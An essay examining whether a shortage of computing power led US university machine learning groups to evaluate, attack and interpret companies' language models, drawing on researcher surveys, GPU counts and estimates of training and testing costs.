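# Whether compute scarcity led university machine learning groups to evaluate, attack and interpret language models

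## The claim and what would have to be true for it to hold

Language models are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then generate their own. Companies train the most capable ones. Many machine learning groups at US universities, including some that used to train competitive models, now study the companies' models instead. Some run tests to measure what a model can do. Others attack it by searching for inputs, called jailbreaks, that get it to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Others examine its internal computation to work out how it produces its outputs, which is called interpretability. Academics often call all of this AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm.

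University groups may have turned to evaluating, attacking and interpreting language models because they lacked compute, the processing power needed to train and run a model. If so, they took up this work because they could afford it and could not afford to build leading models. They may instead have come to think the risks serious or the questions important. The reason matters because a government that buys computers for universities may draw academics away from safety research if shortage led them to it, but may get more safety research if they took it up out of conviction.

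### From building models to studying them

University of Toronto researchers built AlexNet, a landmark image classifier, in 2012, and until 2014 universities produced more of the notable machine learning models each year than anyone else, according to Stanford HAI's policy brief *Expanding Academia’s Role in Public Sector AI* (2024). Togelius and Yannakakis (2023) recalled in *Choose Your Weapon* that ten years earlier an individual with a decent desktop computer and an internet connection could keep up with the best researchers. In the second half of the 2010s, an academic could still train a language model on a handful of GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation, according to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* in the news outlet Transformer.

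Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former language researchers for an oral history of what followed. In October 2018 Google released BERT, a model that anyone could download, and academics rushed to find out what made it work. In June 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which was more than 100 times the size of its predecessor, but this time it kept the code private and charged for access. Some academics disapproved of papers about a private product. Anna Rogers, a computer scientist in Copenhagen, called such work "product testing for free". ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. A year later, the doctoral student Liam Dugan walked the halls of a leading language-processing conference and saw "just prompting and evaluation of language models".

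Not all research that evaluates, attacks or interprets language models is strictly safety research. A paper that measures how well a model multiplies four-digit numbers is an evaluation, but whether it counts as safety research depends largely on whose definition is used. This matters because the claim is that academics made two changes. They moved from building models to studying other people's, and they moved from other subjects to safety. A lack of compute could fully explain why they stopped building models without explaining why they chose safety.

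### Training, and what each kind of access allows

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training sets them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes pre-training, fine-tuning and inference. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Fine-tuning trains the existing model further on a much smaller, more specific dataset, such as a collection of X-ray images. It needs far less compute, though often a lot of human labour. Inference is running the finished model to get an output, which leaves the weights unchanged. A single answer takes little compute, although newer "reasoning" models use more because they work through many intermediate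 steps before they reply.

A group that cannot pay for pre-training may well be able to afford the other two. What it can find out then depends on how much of the model the developer lets it see.

| Access | What the researcher gets | Research it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Replies to typed inputs, through the company's own product | Small tests by hand |
| Paid programming interface (API) | Replies to inputs that the researcher's code sends, sometimes with the probability of each word | Large automated tests; attacks that need only queries |
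| Fine-tuning through an API | A version of the model that the company retrains on the researcher's data | Tests of whether further training brings out hidden abilities or weakens safeguards |
| Downloadable weights | The parameters, and code to run them | Interpretability; attacks that use the model's internals; fine-tuning of any kind |
| Weights plus training data and code | The record of how the developer made the model | Tracing a behaviour back to the data behind it |
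| A full training run | Control over data, design and training objective | Experiments that change how a model comes about |

Researchers call the top two rows black-box access and the downloadable weights white-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts research techniques by the access they need. Test sets and trial-and-error attacks need only queries. Interpretability needs the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes on the way to an output. The more efficient attacks need gradients, which measure how much a small change in the input or the weights would alter the result. Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box, and its definition has changed. The 2024 paper counts fine-tuning as white-box, whereas *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability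 Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box and reserves the white-box label for control over the training objective.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a hidden procedure that may contain several language models, along with processing before and after them. Someone who tests a closed model through a chat window may therefore also be measuring the effect of a filter and attributing it to the language model.

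So academics face two shortages, one of compute and one of access to models. A university with ten thousand GPUs still could not read the weights of a model that a company keeps to itself, and downloadable weights are little use to a group whose machines cannot hold them. Some apparent adaptations to scarce compute may therefore be adaptations to secrecy, and more hardware would not undo them. A few projects remove the secrecy altogether. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a model whose developers released the weights, training code, data-preparation code and intermediate checkpoints, so that outsiders can study a training run they did not pay for. The paper adds that such releases are increasingly rare because the work has grown so costly and complex.

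### A strong form and a weak form

The strong form of the scarcity explanation is that a lack of compute caused academics to turn to safety. On this view, if the same academics had had a large company's computers, most of them would have kept building models and never taken up safety.

The weak form claims only that lack of compute decided which safety questions academics took up, whatever brought them to safety in the first place. On this account, they chose questions that a group can answer by querying a company's model or studying the internals of a small downloadable one, and avoided questions such as whether a change to pre-training would make a very large model safer. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the general argument that unequal access to hardware shapes the questions researchers can pursue. The strong form needs evidence,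 whereas the weak form is easy to believe and, for the groups with the least compute, close to a truism, because they cannot run experiments that do not fit on their machines.

Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) support part of the claim in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*. They argue that academics respond to the compute gap by choosing research that needs less computing and by working on pre-trained models that companies release. This argument isn't specific to safety, and they expected universities to contribute less critical scrutiny of large models as the gap widened, partly because companies might stop sharing them. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) similarly warns that groups without industrial-scale compute may be unable to check what companies claim about their best systems, though they can still study efficient methods, small models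 or applications.

Some people infer from scarce compute that universities will do more safety research, and others infer that they will do less. They could both be partly right. Almost any group can run a black-box test on a public model, but hardly any can thoroughly examine an unreleased one. Whether scarcity increases or reduces universities' safety research overall depends on how much of that research needs little compute.

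### Conviction and other candidates

According to the conviction explanation, academics moved because they changed their minds about what was worth studying. Some came to fear the technology. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of interpretability research, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) write that many newcomers joined the field because of arguments that language models threatened human existence and that understanding them better could reduce the risk. Others thought the models were scientifically important regardless of the danger. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University told Quanta Magazine that she saw no way to understand language without explaining what these models do. Both motives would also apply to a researcher with plenty of GPUs.

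Conviction and scarcity can also both influence the same researcher. Lack of compute may push her out of building models, and conviction may then determine which of the subjects that need less compute she picks. The strong form of the claim requires that lack of compute would have been enough by itself.

Prior expertise is one of three more possible explanations that complicate the claim. Casper and colleagues point out that academics were testing AI systems for privacy leaks and discrimination well before ChatGPT. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that language researchers were publishing analyses of what neural networks learn about grammar as early as 2016. A group with that background was already doing this kind of work when the rest of the field took an interest in it.

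Grants are another possible explanation. Allen and Taufer observe in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) that when promotion depends on winning funding, faculty may reasonably pursue what is fundable over what they think most important. Philanthropists worried about AI risk have put large sums into the field. One of them, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million to universities, non-profits and individual researchers since January 2024, according to Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving. The effect of grants is hard to separate from that of scarcity, because a group that is short of money for GPUs also pays close attention to what funders want.

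The novelty of chatbots could also explain the shift. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues, 2024) describes an "existential crisis" among language researchers set off by the success of ChatGPT. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI told Quanta Magazine that many of the problems his colleagues were working on disappeared in a day. Researchers who lose their problems need a new subject however many GPUs they own, and the chatbot that solved the old problems is the obvious one.

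### What the scarcity explanation predicts

The argument requires that universities are short of compute and that testing, attacking and interpreting models costs much less than training them. Hardware surveys can help check the first condition, and cost studies the second. If either is false, the explanation fails and its predictions don't matter. If both are true, the scarcity explanation implies several things that its rivals do not, or at least not as strongly.

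Groups with less compute should choose these subjects more often than groups with more. Evidence could come from a survey of researchers' hardware and research topics, or from publication records matched to each institution's hardware. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that many elite universities have student societies that discuss existential risk and interpretability over meals, and elite universities also tend to own more GPUs. Exposure to arguments for working on these subjects may therefore rise with compute, which could hide a real effect of scarcity.

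If the claim holds, companies should choose these subjects less often, because they have ample compute. Publication records can show whether they do, provided the comparison uses shares of research rather than raw counts, since a very large company may publish more safety papers than any university while devoting a smaller share of its research to them. Even shares need careful interpretation because, as Besiroglu and colleagues point out, companies have commercial reasons to learn where their models fail. Some safety work at companies is therefore compatible with scarcity having driven the academics. Companies also do not publish everything, and a former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review of papers influenced which projects staff were willing to start.

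If scarcity explains the choice of research, groups that receive more compute should move away from safety and back towards building models. This prediction is the closest to an experiment, because it compares the same people before and after they get more compute. Evidence could come from the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme that gives researchers computing, data and access to models, from universities that buy large clusters, or from academics who take jobs at companies. If conviction explains the choice instead, the same people should do the same kind of research on a larger scale. Allocation rules can make the results hard to interpret, however. Besiroglu and colleagues recommended that public computing schemes favour interpretability, safety and security, and under such a rule a group might continue safety research to keep its access to GPUs.

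The compute behind leading models grew over many years, so if scarcity caused the shift to safety, the shift should also have built up over years and come earliest in the subfields where costs rose first. A sudden jump after November 2022 would fit the novelty of chatbots better. Dated publication records and the histories of particular groups can help establish the timing. A sharp jump would not quite rule out scarcity, because a shortage that academics had tolerated for years may have begun to matter only when ChatGPT made their older, cheaper subjects obsolete.

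Finally, if the claim holds, academics who don't work on safety should also have moved to research that needs little compute. Togelius and Yannakakis, writing for colleagues in despair about competing with companies, listed about a dozen ways to carry on. One is to analyse released models and find ways to break them. Others include working on toy problems, building small models that run on a phone or in a car, fine-tuning models that others have trained, and choosing fields too obscure for companies to bother with. Publication records across machine learning can show whether academics went in all these directions. If they did, scarcity does influence university research, but that result would partly support the strong form of the claim and partly weaken it, because a need for little compute, which many subjects share, cannot alone explain why so many people chose to study released models.

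Researchers' own accounts bear on the counterfactual more directly than any of these records, since only the researcher has much idea what she would have done with a thousand GPUs. Her answer should be discounted somewhat, because she may prefer to say she chose the work out of conviction, or may emphasize the lack of compute to help her case for more. What her group published before and after the shortage began to affect it is a useful check on either account.

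## What surveys and hardware counts say about university computing

Most people who write about university computing assume that compute is scarce, as the scarcity explanation requires. Stanford HAI says companies have more than a thousand times as much compute as universities. In EDUCAUSE Review's *The Best AI Researcher in the World Isn't Coming to Your Campus* (2026), Steven Goodman, a technology director at Marquette University, describes a provost trying to recruit a brilliant machine learning researcher. The researcher asks about the university's computers, and an awkward pause follows. Researchers gave more mixed answers when two teams surveyed them in 2021 and 2022.

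### Language researchers in 2021

*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional society for research on language and computers. The survey went out by email and on Twitter and received 312 answers over 17 days in July 2021, a year after GPT-3 and 16 months before ChatGPT. About three-quarters of the respondents were students or academics, and the rest worked for companies. Fewer than half lived in the Americas, so the results don't describe US universities specifically.

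Of the 229 respondents who said how many GPUs they had, 62% had fewer than eight. Another team had shown that eight GPUs could train BERT, Google's 2018 model, in a day with some efficiency measures, so most respondents would have struggled to repeat a three-year-old result. In the survey, 57.4% said that a lack of compute had stopped them in the previous year from running an experiment important to one of their projects, while 36.2% said it had not. About a third often or always lacked the compute to reproduce other people's results, and 30% had received reviews asking for experiments they could not afford.

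Lee and colleagues nevertheless found no significant difference between academia and industry in the number of GPUs respondents had. Fifteen respondents held 85.6% of the roughly 11,200 GPUs reported, or about 640 each, and one of them had 3,000. The 88% of respondents with the least hardware had about five each. When holdings are this uneven, a group's average depends heavily on which of the few largest holders answered, so a test that compares averages will rarely find a clear difference between groups.

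The result is weaker evidence of equality than it sounds. Lee and colleagues compared students, postdocs, professors, and researchers at small and large companies. A test that ranks respondents instead of averaging them did detect a difference somewhere among the five groups, and people at large companies reported the most GPUs, but the comparisons between pairs of groups did not pass a strict statistical threshold. The survey indicates that the widest gap was between a handful of people and everyone else, including the academics and most company researchers.

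Researchers at small companies had among the fewest GPUs, yet they had the least trouble running their experiments. Whether researchers report a shortage evidently depends on what they are trying to do as well as on how many GPUs they have.

### The Georgetown survey

In June 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed a wider range of AI researchers in the United States. For *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) listed 27,172 people who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021, and added 3,894 people in AI jobs at companies. They received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. Of those who finished, 67% worked in universities and 29% in companies.

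Gelles and colleagues asked each respondent about the project that had contributed most to their field in the past five years. Ninety per cent said specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to its success, while 52% said the same of large amounts of compute and 51% of unique data. About half said they would first hire people if the budget of their current project doubled. Around a fifth would first buy compute, and a similar share would spend the money on data.

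The team also asked how often, over the past two years, various shortages had led respondents to reject, revise or abandon a project. Respondents rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute. But about 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they were short of compute, and 57% had rejected one for that reason, almost exactly the share of Lee and colleagues' respondents who had missed an important experiment. The two questions differ, so the match is partly luck, but compute was a common obstacle in both surveys.

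Academics had spent much less money than company researchers on their most compute-intensive project, yet they reported about the same number of GPU-hours. Gelles and colleagues trust the GPU-hours more, because many academics use machines that their university has already paid for and may report the cost as zero. However, an hour on an old GPU counts the same as an hour on a new one that is several times faster, and the team accepts that academics may have used slower chips. Academics were more likely than company researchers to say that their need for compute had outgrown their access to it over the previous two years, but they were not significantly more worried that a lack of compute would limit their contributions over the next decade.

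Heavy users were the exception. Respondents whose biggest projects had taken more GPU-hours worried more about compute, and academics at the top of the range worried more than any other group. Heavy users also changed their plans more often because they lacked compute, and gave the shortage more weight as a reason to leave academia. Most academics did not see it as a major reason to leave, according to CSET's earlier report on the same survey.

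### Why the Georgetown answers differ from the common account

The survey's date explains part of the conflict, because respondents answered in June 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Of those respondents, 59% strongly agreed that compute had driven the previous decade's progress in AI, but only 40% expected it to drive the next decade's. For better algorithms, the share rose from 31% to 53%. People who expected compute to matter less had little reason to worry about running out of it, and a survey today might well get different answers.

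The early dates also support the scarcity explanation in one respect, because Lee and colleagues found a widespread compute shortage among language researchers well before the rush to study chatbots.

Who answered matters more, I think one can fairly say, than when.

Gelles and colleagues received answers from fewer than 2% of the email addresses on their list. CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, the public record of the survey's methods, mentions 47 more answers gathered through personal networks and reports that they did not change the main results. This is mildly reassuring, but it provides no information about the people who ignored the email.

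The respondents also worked in many fields of AI. When asked which, 151 people ticked computer vision, 143 language, 80 reinforcement learning and 72 robotics. A roboticist may well run short of good engineers long before running short of GPUs. Musser, who led CSET's report, wrote in The Hill that policy should respond to AI as a whole and not to "a few important but anomalous language models". That is a reasonable view of AI policy, but the academics who now test, attack and interpret language models study the anomalous case. Gelles and colleagues list language modellers among the groups with unusual needs, but say they had too few in their sample to draw strong conclusions.

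The company sample was just as broad. It included engineers at start-ups and ordinary large firms, most of whom have probably never trained a frontier model. Academics used about as many GPU-hours as this group, but they could still have far less compute than the few companies at the frontier.

A third possibility is that researchers who have already changed subject no longer report a shortage. Gelles and Kinoshita favour this explanation in AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024). They were surprised that researchers didn't put compute first, and came to think that academics with little compute had already settled into subfields and projects that don't need much. One survey respondent, who saw several lifetimes' worth of such projects, described doing this on purpose: "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things".

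If they are right, the scarcity explanation would lead us to expect the low concern found in the survey. But we would also expect it if these researchers had never wanted more compute. Gelles and colleagues raise this possibility when they suggest that people who like compute-intensive research choose it, use a lot of compute and then worry about getting more. If complaints count as evidence of scarcity and silence counts as evidence that people have adapted to it, this kind of question cannot test the claim. Low concern should therefore count only slightly against the scarcity explanation.

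### Counting the machines

Unlike survey answers, hardware counts don't depend on what people are used to. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions*, compared the large computer clusters at more than 50 US research institutions with those of national laboratories and companies. They estimate that between 2020 and 2025 capacity grew by about 18% a year at universities, 43% at national laboratories and 78% in industry. At those rates, capacity slightly more than doubled at universities over the five years, while it grew about sixfold at national laboratories and eighteenfold in industry.

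The order is believable, but the numbers are uncertain. Shu and colleagues do not explain how they calculated them. Their example for the laboratories is a rise from 0.20 to 1.74 exaflops (billion billion operations a second) between the best machines of 2020 and 2024, which is over 70% a year, not 43%. They also rate the companies' machines on the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses and the laboratories' on high-precision arithmetic. A chip can do far more low-precision operations each second, so the comparison overstates industry's computing power relative to the laboratories'.

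Universities have also bought more large computers since then. In June 2026 Texas A&M (2026) announced that its new machine, VISION, was the highest-ranked US academic supercomputer and number 66 in the world. In August University at Buffalo's *Empire AI Beta now fully online* (2026) described another machine, shared by New York institutions, as the most powerful academic research computer in the country. By November Yarbrough's *Horizon Opens to Early Users* (2026) gave that title to Horizon, at the University of Texas at Austin. Georgia Tech (2026) opened another large machine, Nexus, to researchers nationwide in October. The three claims to first place may use different measures, but three in five months suggest that university computing is growing faster.

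GPU counts are easier to compare than rankings. The counts below come from Stanford HAI, Shu and colleagues, Harvard's Kempner Institute, Stanford's *Marlowe Enables Next-Gen AI and Data-Driven Discovery at Scale*, Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Research Photo* (2024) and UVA Research News' *36 Grace Hopper Superchips Coming to UVA to Support Brain Data Research* (2026). Nvidia's H100 was the best GPU available in 2024. It came after the A100 and before the H200.

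| Owner | GPUs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard, Kempner Institute | 1,144 after its latest expansion, including 384 H100s and 424 H200s | Kempner Institute |
| University of Florida, HiPerGator AI | 1,120 A100s | Shu and colleagues |
| University of Texas at Austin | 600 H100s, announced in 2024 | Stanford HAI |
| Princeton | 300 H100s, April 2024 | Princeton Alumni Weekly |
| Stanford, Marlowe | 248 H100s | Stanford |
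| University of Virginia | 36 Grace Hopper chips for brain research, August 2026 | UVA Research News |
| xAI | 100,000 H100s in one cluster, 2024 | Stanford HAI |
| Meta | 350,000 H100s, planned purchase announced in 2024 | Stanford HAI |
| Microsoft | 1.8 million H100s, planned for the end of 2024 | Stanford HAI |

The company figures are two years old and lower than today's, but even then xAI's single cluster had nearly 90 times as many GPUs as the Kempner Institute has after its expansion. No university in the table has close to the hardware needed to pre-train a frontier model. Money alone would not close this gap quickly. Goodman points out that universities built their data centres for racks that draw 5 to 15 kilowatts, while a rack of current AI chips can draw 60 to 100.

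A university's total GPU count is also a poor guide to what one group can use. More than 190 research groups share Stanford's 248 GPUs, or about 1.3 GPUs per group if they all ran jobs at once. According to Stanford HAI, academics who have any GPUs typically have one to eight. Company totals, such as Microsoft's 1.8 million GPUs, also overstate what researchers can use, because much of that hardware serves customers.

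These counts confirm the first condition of the scarcity explanation only for training models that compete with the companies' best. A thousand GPUs, or even eight, may be plenty for studying a model that somebody else has trained.

### What a researcher at OpenAI uses in a day

Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of computing a day to run AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how much coding agents speed up the company's research. Three days later, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) put the top researchers' use at up to $23,000 a day.

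At $600 a day, the median researcher would spend the equivalent of the average US computer science professor's salary, which Stanford HAI puts at $113,000, in about 188 working days. This spending is hard to compare with university computing in dollars because a university may charge its researchers less than the full cost. Shu and colleagues note that the University of Florida lets its own research groups buy a year's use of a GPU for $260, while central funds cover power, cooling and staff.

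The money goes on inference, mainly for agents that write code and help with experiments, and a count of training GPUs leaves this out. Company researchers now have a lot of automated help that most professors could not buy from a grant. OpenAI is giving 100,000 academic researchers free access to ChatGPT's most advanced models, which should narrow the gap somewhat, though access to a chatbot is not the same as hundreds of dollars' worth of agents every day. The gap may well affect what academics work on from now on, but it is much too recent to explain why they turned to evaluating and attacking language models several years ago.

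### From a shortage to a change of subject

A survey can show that people had an experiment in mind and could not run it, who had this problem most often, and what they would buy with more money. Showing that they changed subject takes further evidence, because someone who gives up one large experiment may run a smaller one on the same question. Most of the Georgetown respondents had rejected a project for lack of compute at least once, which is some evidence that compute shapes what people work on. It does not show whether they moved to safety, moved to another subject that needs little compute, or stayed in the same subject.

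Neither team collected the data needed to tell whether scarce compute led academics to evaluate, attack and interpret language models. Lee and colleagues did not ask respondents what they worked on. Gelles and colleagues did, but their main category for language includes both people who train language models and people who test them. Both teams surveyed people only once, so neither could compare the same person's research before and after a shortage began. CSET's ethics rules prevent it from releasing the Georgetown answers, so outsiders cannot match them to respondents' publications. Besiroglu and colleagues instead used publication records, which show what people worked on but not what they wanted to work on.

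Both surveys also miss academics who left their universities. A researcher who moved to a company for its GPUs would count as industry, and one who gave up research would probably not appear. The academics who remain are disproportionately those who could tolerate the compute they had.

Turnover can also hide the effect of scarce compute from surveys. Suppose a professor stopped training language models in 2020 because her group could no longer afford it, and began testing other people's. A student who joined in 2023 has only ever tested models. If a survey asked him whether a lack of compute had ever made him change his plans, he could truthfully answer no, even though that is why his group tests models.

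## What training, testing and analysing a language model cost

The scarcity explanation also requires that testing, attacking and interpreting language models take much less compute than training them. A few rules of thumb are enough to check this. Their units are FLOP (single additions or multiplications) and tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes).

### Rules of thumb for compute and memory

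For each token, a model multiplies every parameter by a number and adds the result to a total, which makes two operations per parameter. Training takes about four more, because the computer then works backwards through the model to find how much each parameter contributed to the error. So:

- training takes about 6 × parameters × training tokens FLOP;
- inference takes about 2 × parameters FLOP per token.

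Both rules leave out smaller computations, such as relating each token of a long text to the earlier ones. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only those parameters count.

A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens of text is small by company standards. Training it takes 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. An A100 can do at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ low-precision operations a second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data, so a well-run training job might reach 40% of that rate. A machine with eight A100s would then need about 2.7 years.

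Suppose a university group downloads the finished model and runs 10,000 test prompts of 1,000 tokens each through it. Each token takes 14 billion FLOP, so the whole test takes 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly 1/600,000 of what training took. A single A100 running at 40% of its maximum speed would finish in about 20 minutes. Writing long answers uses a GPU less efficiently than reading prompts, because the model has to finish each token before it starts the next. Even at 5% of the maximum speed, the test would take two and a half hours.

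The ratio of training compute to testing compute, 600,000, is three times the number of training tokens divided by the number of test tokens. It does not depend on the size of the model, because the number of parameters is in both formulas and cancels out. A group would have to run 6 trillion tokens through a model before testing used as much compute as training.

Fine-tuning follows the training formula but uses far less text. Fine-tuning the same model once on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens takes 4.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is three times as much as the test and 1/200,000 of the original training. Attacks that use gradients also need a backward pass through the model, so each attempt takes up to three times as much compute as a plain query of the same length. Such an attack may take thousands of attempts, but at 1,000 tokens each, they add up to only millions of tokens.

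Memory is often a tighter limit than time. Running a model takes about two bytes per parameter, so the 7-billion-parameter model needs 14 gigabytes (GB) and fits on a good gaming card with 24 GB. Training it with Adam, the standard optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), takes about sixteen bytes per parameter: two for the parameter, two for its gradient, and twelve for a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages that Adam uses to decide how far to adjust it. Training therefore needs 112 GB before counting any intermediate values, more than the 80 GB on the largest A100.

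Memory also limits fine-tuning, so a group may have enough computing time to fine-tune a model but not enough memory to hold it. Groups usually deal with this by freezing the original parameters and training a small set of extra ones, which brings the memory needed much closer to what running the model takes. This is not enough for the very largest open-weight models (open-weight means the parameters can be downloaded), some of which are too big even to run on an eight-GPU machine at two bytes per parameter.

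### The price of a frontier model

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP into dollars by dividing the FLOP by the number of operations a GPU actually performs in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly rental price. They assume that pre-training reaches 15% to 35% of the maximum speed of an H800, a chip with the same maximum speed as an H100, and that renting one costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. On those assumptions, pre-training the 7-billion-parameter model would cost about $100,000 to $470,000. That is a lot for a university group, but some research grants are larger.

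A frontier model costs roughly a thousand times more to train. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks the computing used for AI, lists the training of xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, but warns that these estimates are significantly uncertain because xAI's public statements are vague.

| Task | FLOP | GPU time | Cost |
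|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 prompts | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 20 minutes on an A100 | Under $3 |
| Fine-tuning it on 10,000 examples | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ | 1 A100-hour | Under $3 |
| Pre-training it on 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10²² | 190,000 A100-hours | $100,000 to $470,000 |
| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 246 million H100-hours | $490 million |

The times in the first three rows assume 40% of the maximum speed. The costs assume Denain and Wu's slower speeds, including 5% of the maximum for the test.

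Stanford's 248 H100s, running at 40% of their maximum speed, could pre-train the 7-billion-parameter model in about ten days if the roughly 190 research groups that share them used them for nothing else. Training Grok 4 would take about 160 years. A well-equipped university can therefore train a small language model, but one research group with an ordinary share of the machines can't, and neither can train a frontier model.

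Some leading models take less compute than Grok 4. Anthropic disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure includes training after pre-training, as backslashN points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic said this only of most models, so its largest may have used more. At Grok 4's price per operation, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $100 million. Stanford's machines would need more than 30 years to perform that many operations.

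The trend in training costs is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020, and training costs by a factor of 3.5 a year. But Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's cost estimates and finds that the most expensive run to date cost only about ten times as much as GPT-4 did in 2023. Growth by a factor of 3.5 a year would have produced a much larger increase by 2026. Either costs have risen more slowly recently, or companies no longer disclose enough about their largest runs for anyone to estimate what those runs cost.

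The final training run is also only part of the cost. Denain and Wu estimate that such runs took about 10% of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024, 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its competitor MiniMax. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. A university group can avoid much of this spending only if it copies a published training recipe instead of trying its own ideas.

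Testing has become cheaper. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, calculates that the cost of reaching a given score on a set of benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that scoring 75% on a hard science exam with OpenAI's o3 once cost 30 cents a question. At that price, 10,000 questions would cost $3,000, which many groups could afford. The fall in price helps less with the newest models, and testing agents on long tasks is getting more expensive.

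### What academics can pre-train

Many academics assume that they can't pre-train models. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues at Brown University tested this assumption in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). They surveyed academics about their hardware, then measured how long it would take to train well-known models on it.

Fifty researchers at 35 institutions in several countries answered the survey in April 2024, and about 60% were doctoral students. The team recruited them by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels, so the sample is small and self-selected. Still, the team asked how long each person could use a given number of GPUs for one experiment, which is more informative than a university's total number of GPUs.

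Typically, a respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Those with more resources could use four for weeks, or eight to sixteen for days. Only 10% of respondents had access to H100s. A professor at an American liberal arts college had only a desktop computer with four RTX 3090 gaming cards. Renting was rarely an alternative, since 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Khandelwal and colleagues put the cost of owning a machine with eight A100s at under $200,000, and the cost of reserving one from Amazon for five years at about $650,000.

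Between 70% and 80% of respondents used GPUs for fine-tuning, inference and training small models, and 57% used them to analyse models. Only 17% pre-trained models, all with fewer than a billion parameters. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing at three out of five or lower, where three meant that they could run many but not all of the experiments they wanted. Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that most respondents would run kinds of experiment that need more computing if they had the hardware. This somewhat supports the scarcity explanation, although a researcher who gives a three may only want to fine-tune a larger model or spend less time waiting for a GPU, which took some respondents two or three days.

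For the second part, the team used about 2,000 GPU-hours to time nearly 3,000 combinations of model, hardware and settings. For each combination, they found the largest batch of data that fitted in memory, timed three passes through the model and three updates of its parameters, and scaled the result up to estimate the length of the full training run. They kept the original recipe, including the amount of data, so that a group could reproduce the original model. The table gives the estimated training time in days with the best settings they found. Pythia is a family of open language models from 2023 whose developers also released the training data, RoBERTa is a 2019 successor to BERT, and Mamba is a language model with a different internal design from the other two.

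| Model and parameters | 4 RTX 3090s | 4 A100s | 8 A100s | 8 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 35 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 77 | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 485 | 71 | 35 | 15 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 1,769 | 170 | 77 | 32 |
| RoBERTa, 350 million | 266 | 100 | 50 | 23 |
| Mamba, 2.8 billion | 444 | 133 | 67 | 37 |

A group with four A100s for a few weeks could therefore reproduce the billion-parameter Pythia model, which its developers trained on 64 GPUs in three days. The hardware for one run costs about $800 if the group owns eight A100s and spreads their price over five years. The professor with four gaming cards could reproduce the smallest Pythia model in a week. No single GPU could train the 6.9-billion-parameter model, even with every memory-saving method the team tried.

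Training time depends as much on the amount of data as on the size of the model. RoBERTa has an eighth as many parameters as the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model but takes longer to train on A100s or H100s, because its developers ran about seven times as many tokens through it. Khandelwal and colleagues mention OLMo-1B, a newer model about the size of Pythia-1B but trained on ten times as much text. Reproducing it would take roughly ten times as long, or about half a year on four A100s. A model similar to the one that takes 77 days in the table took 2.7 years in the worked example, mostly because its developer used nearly seven times as much text.

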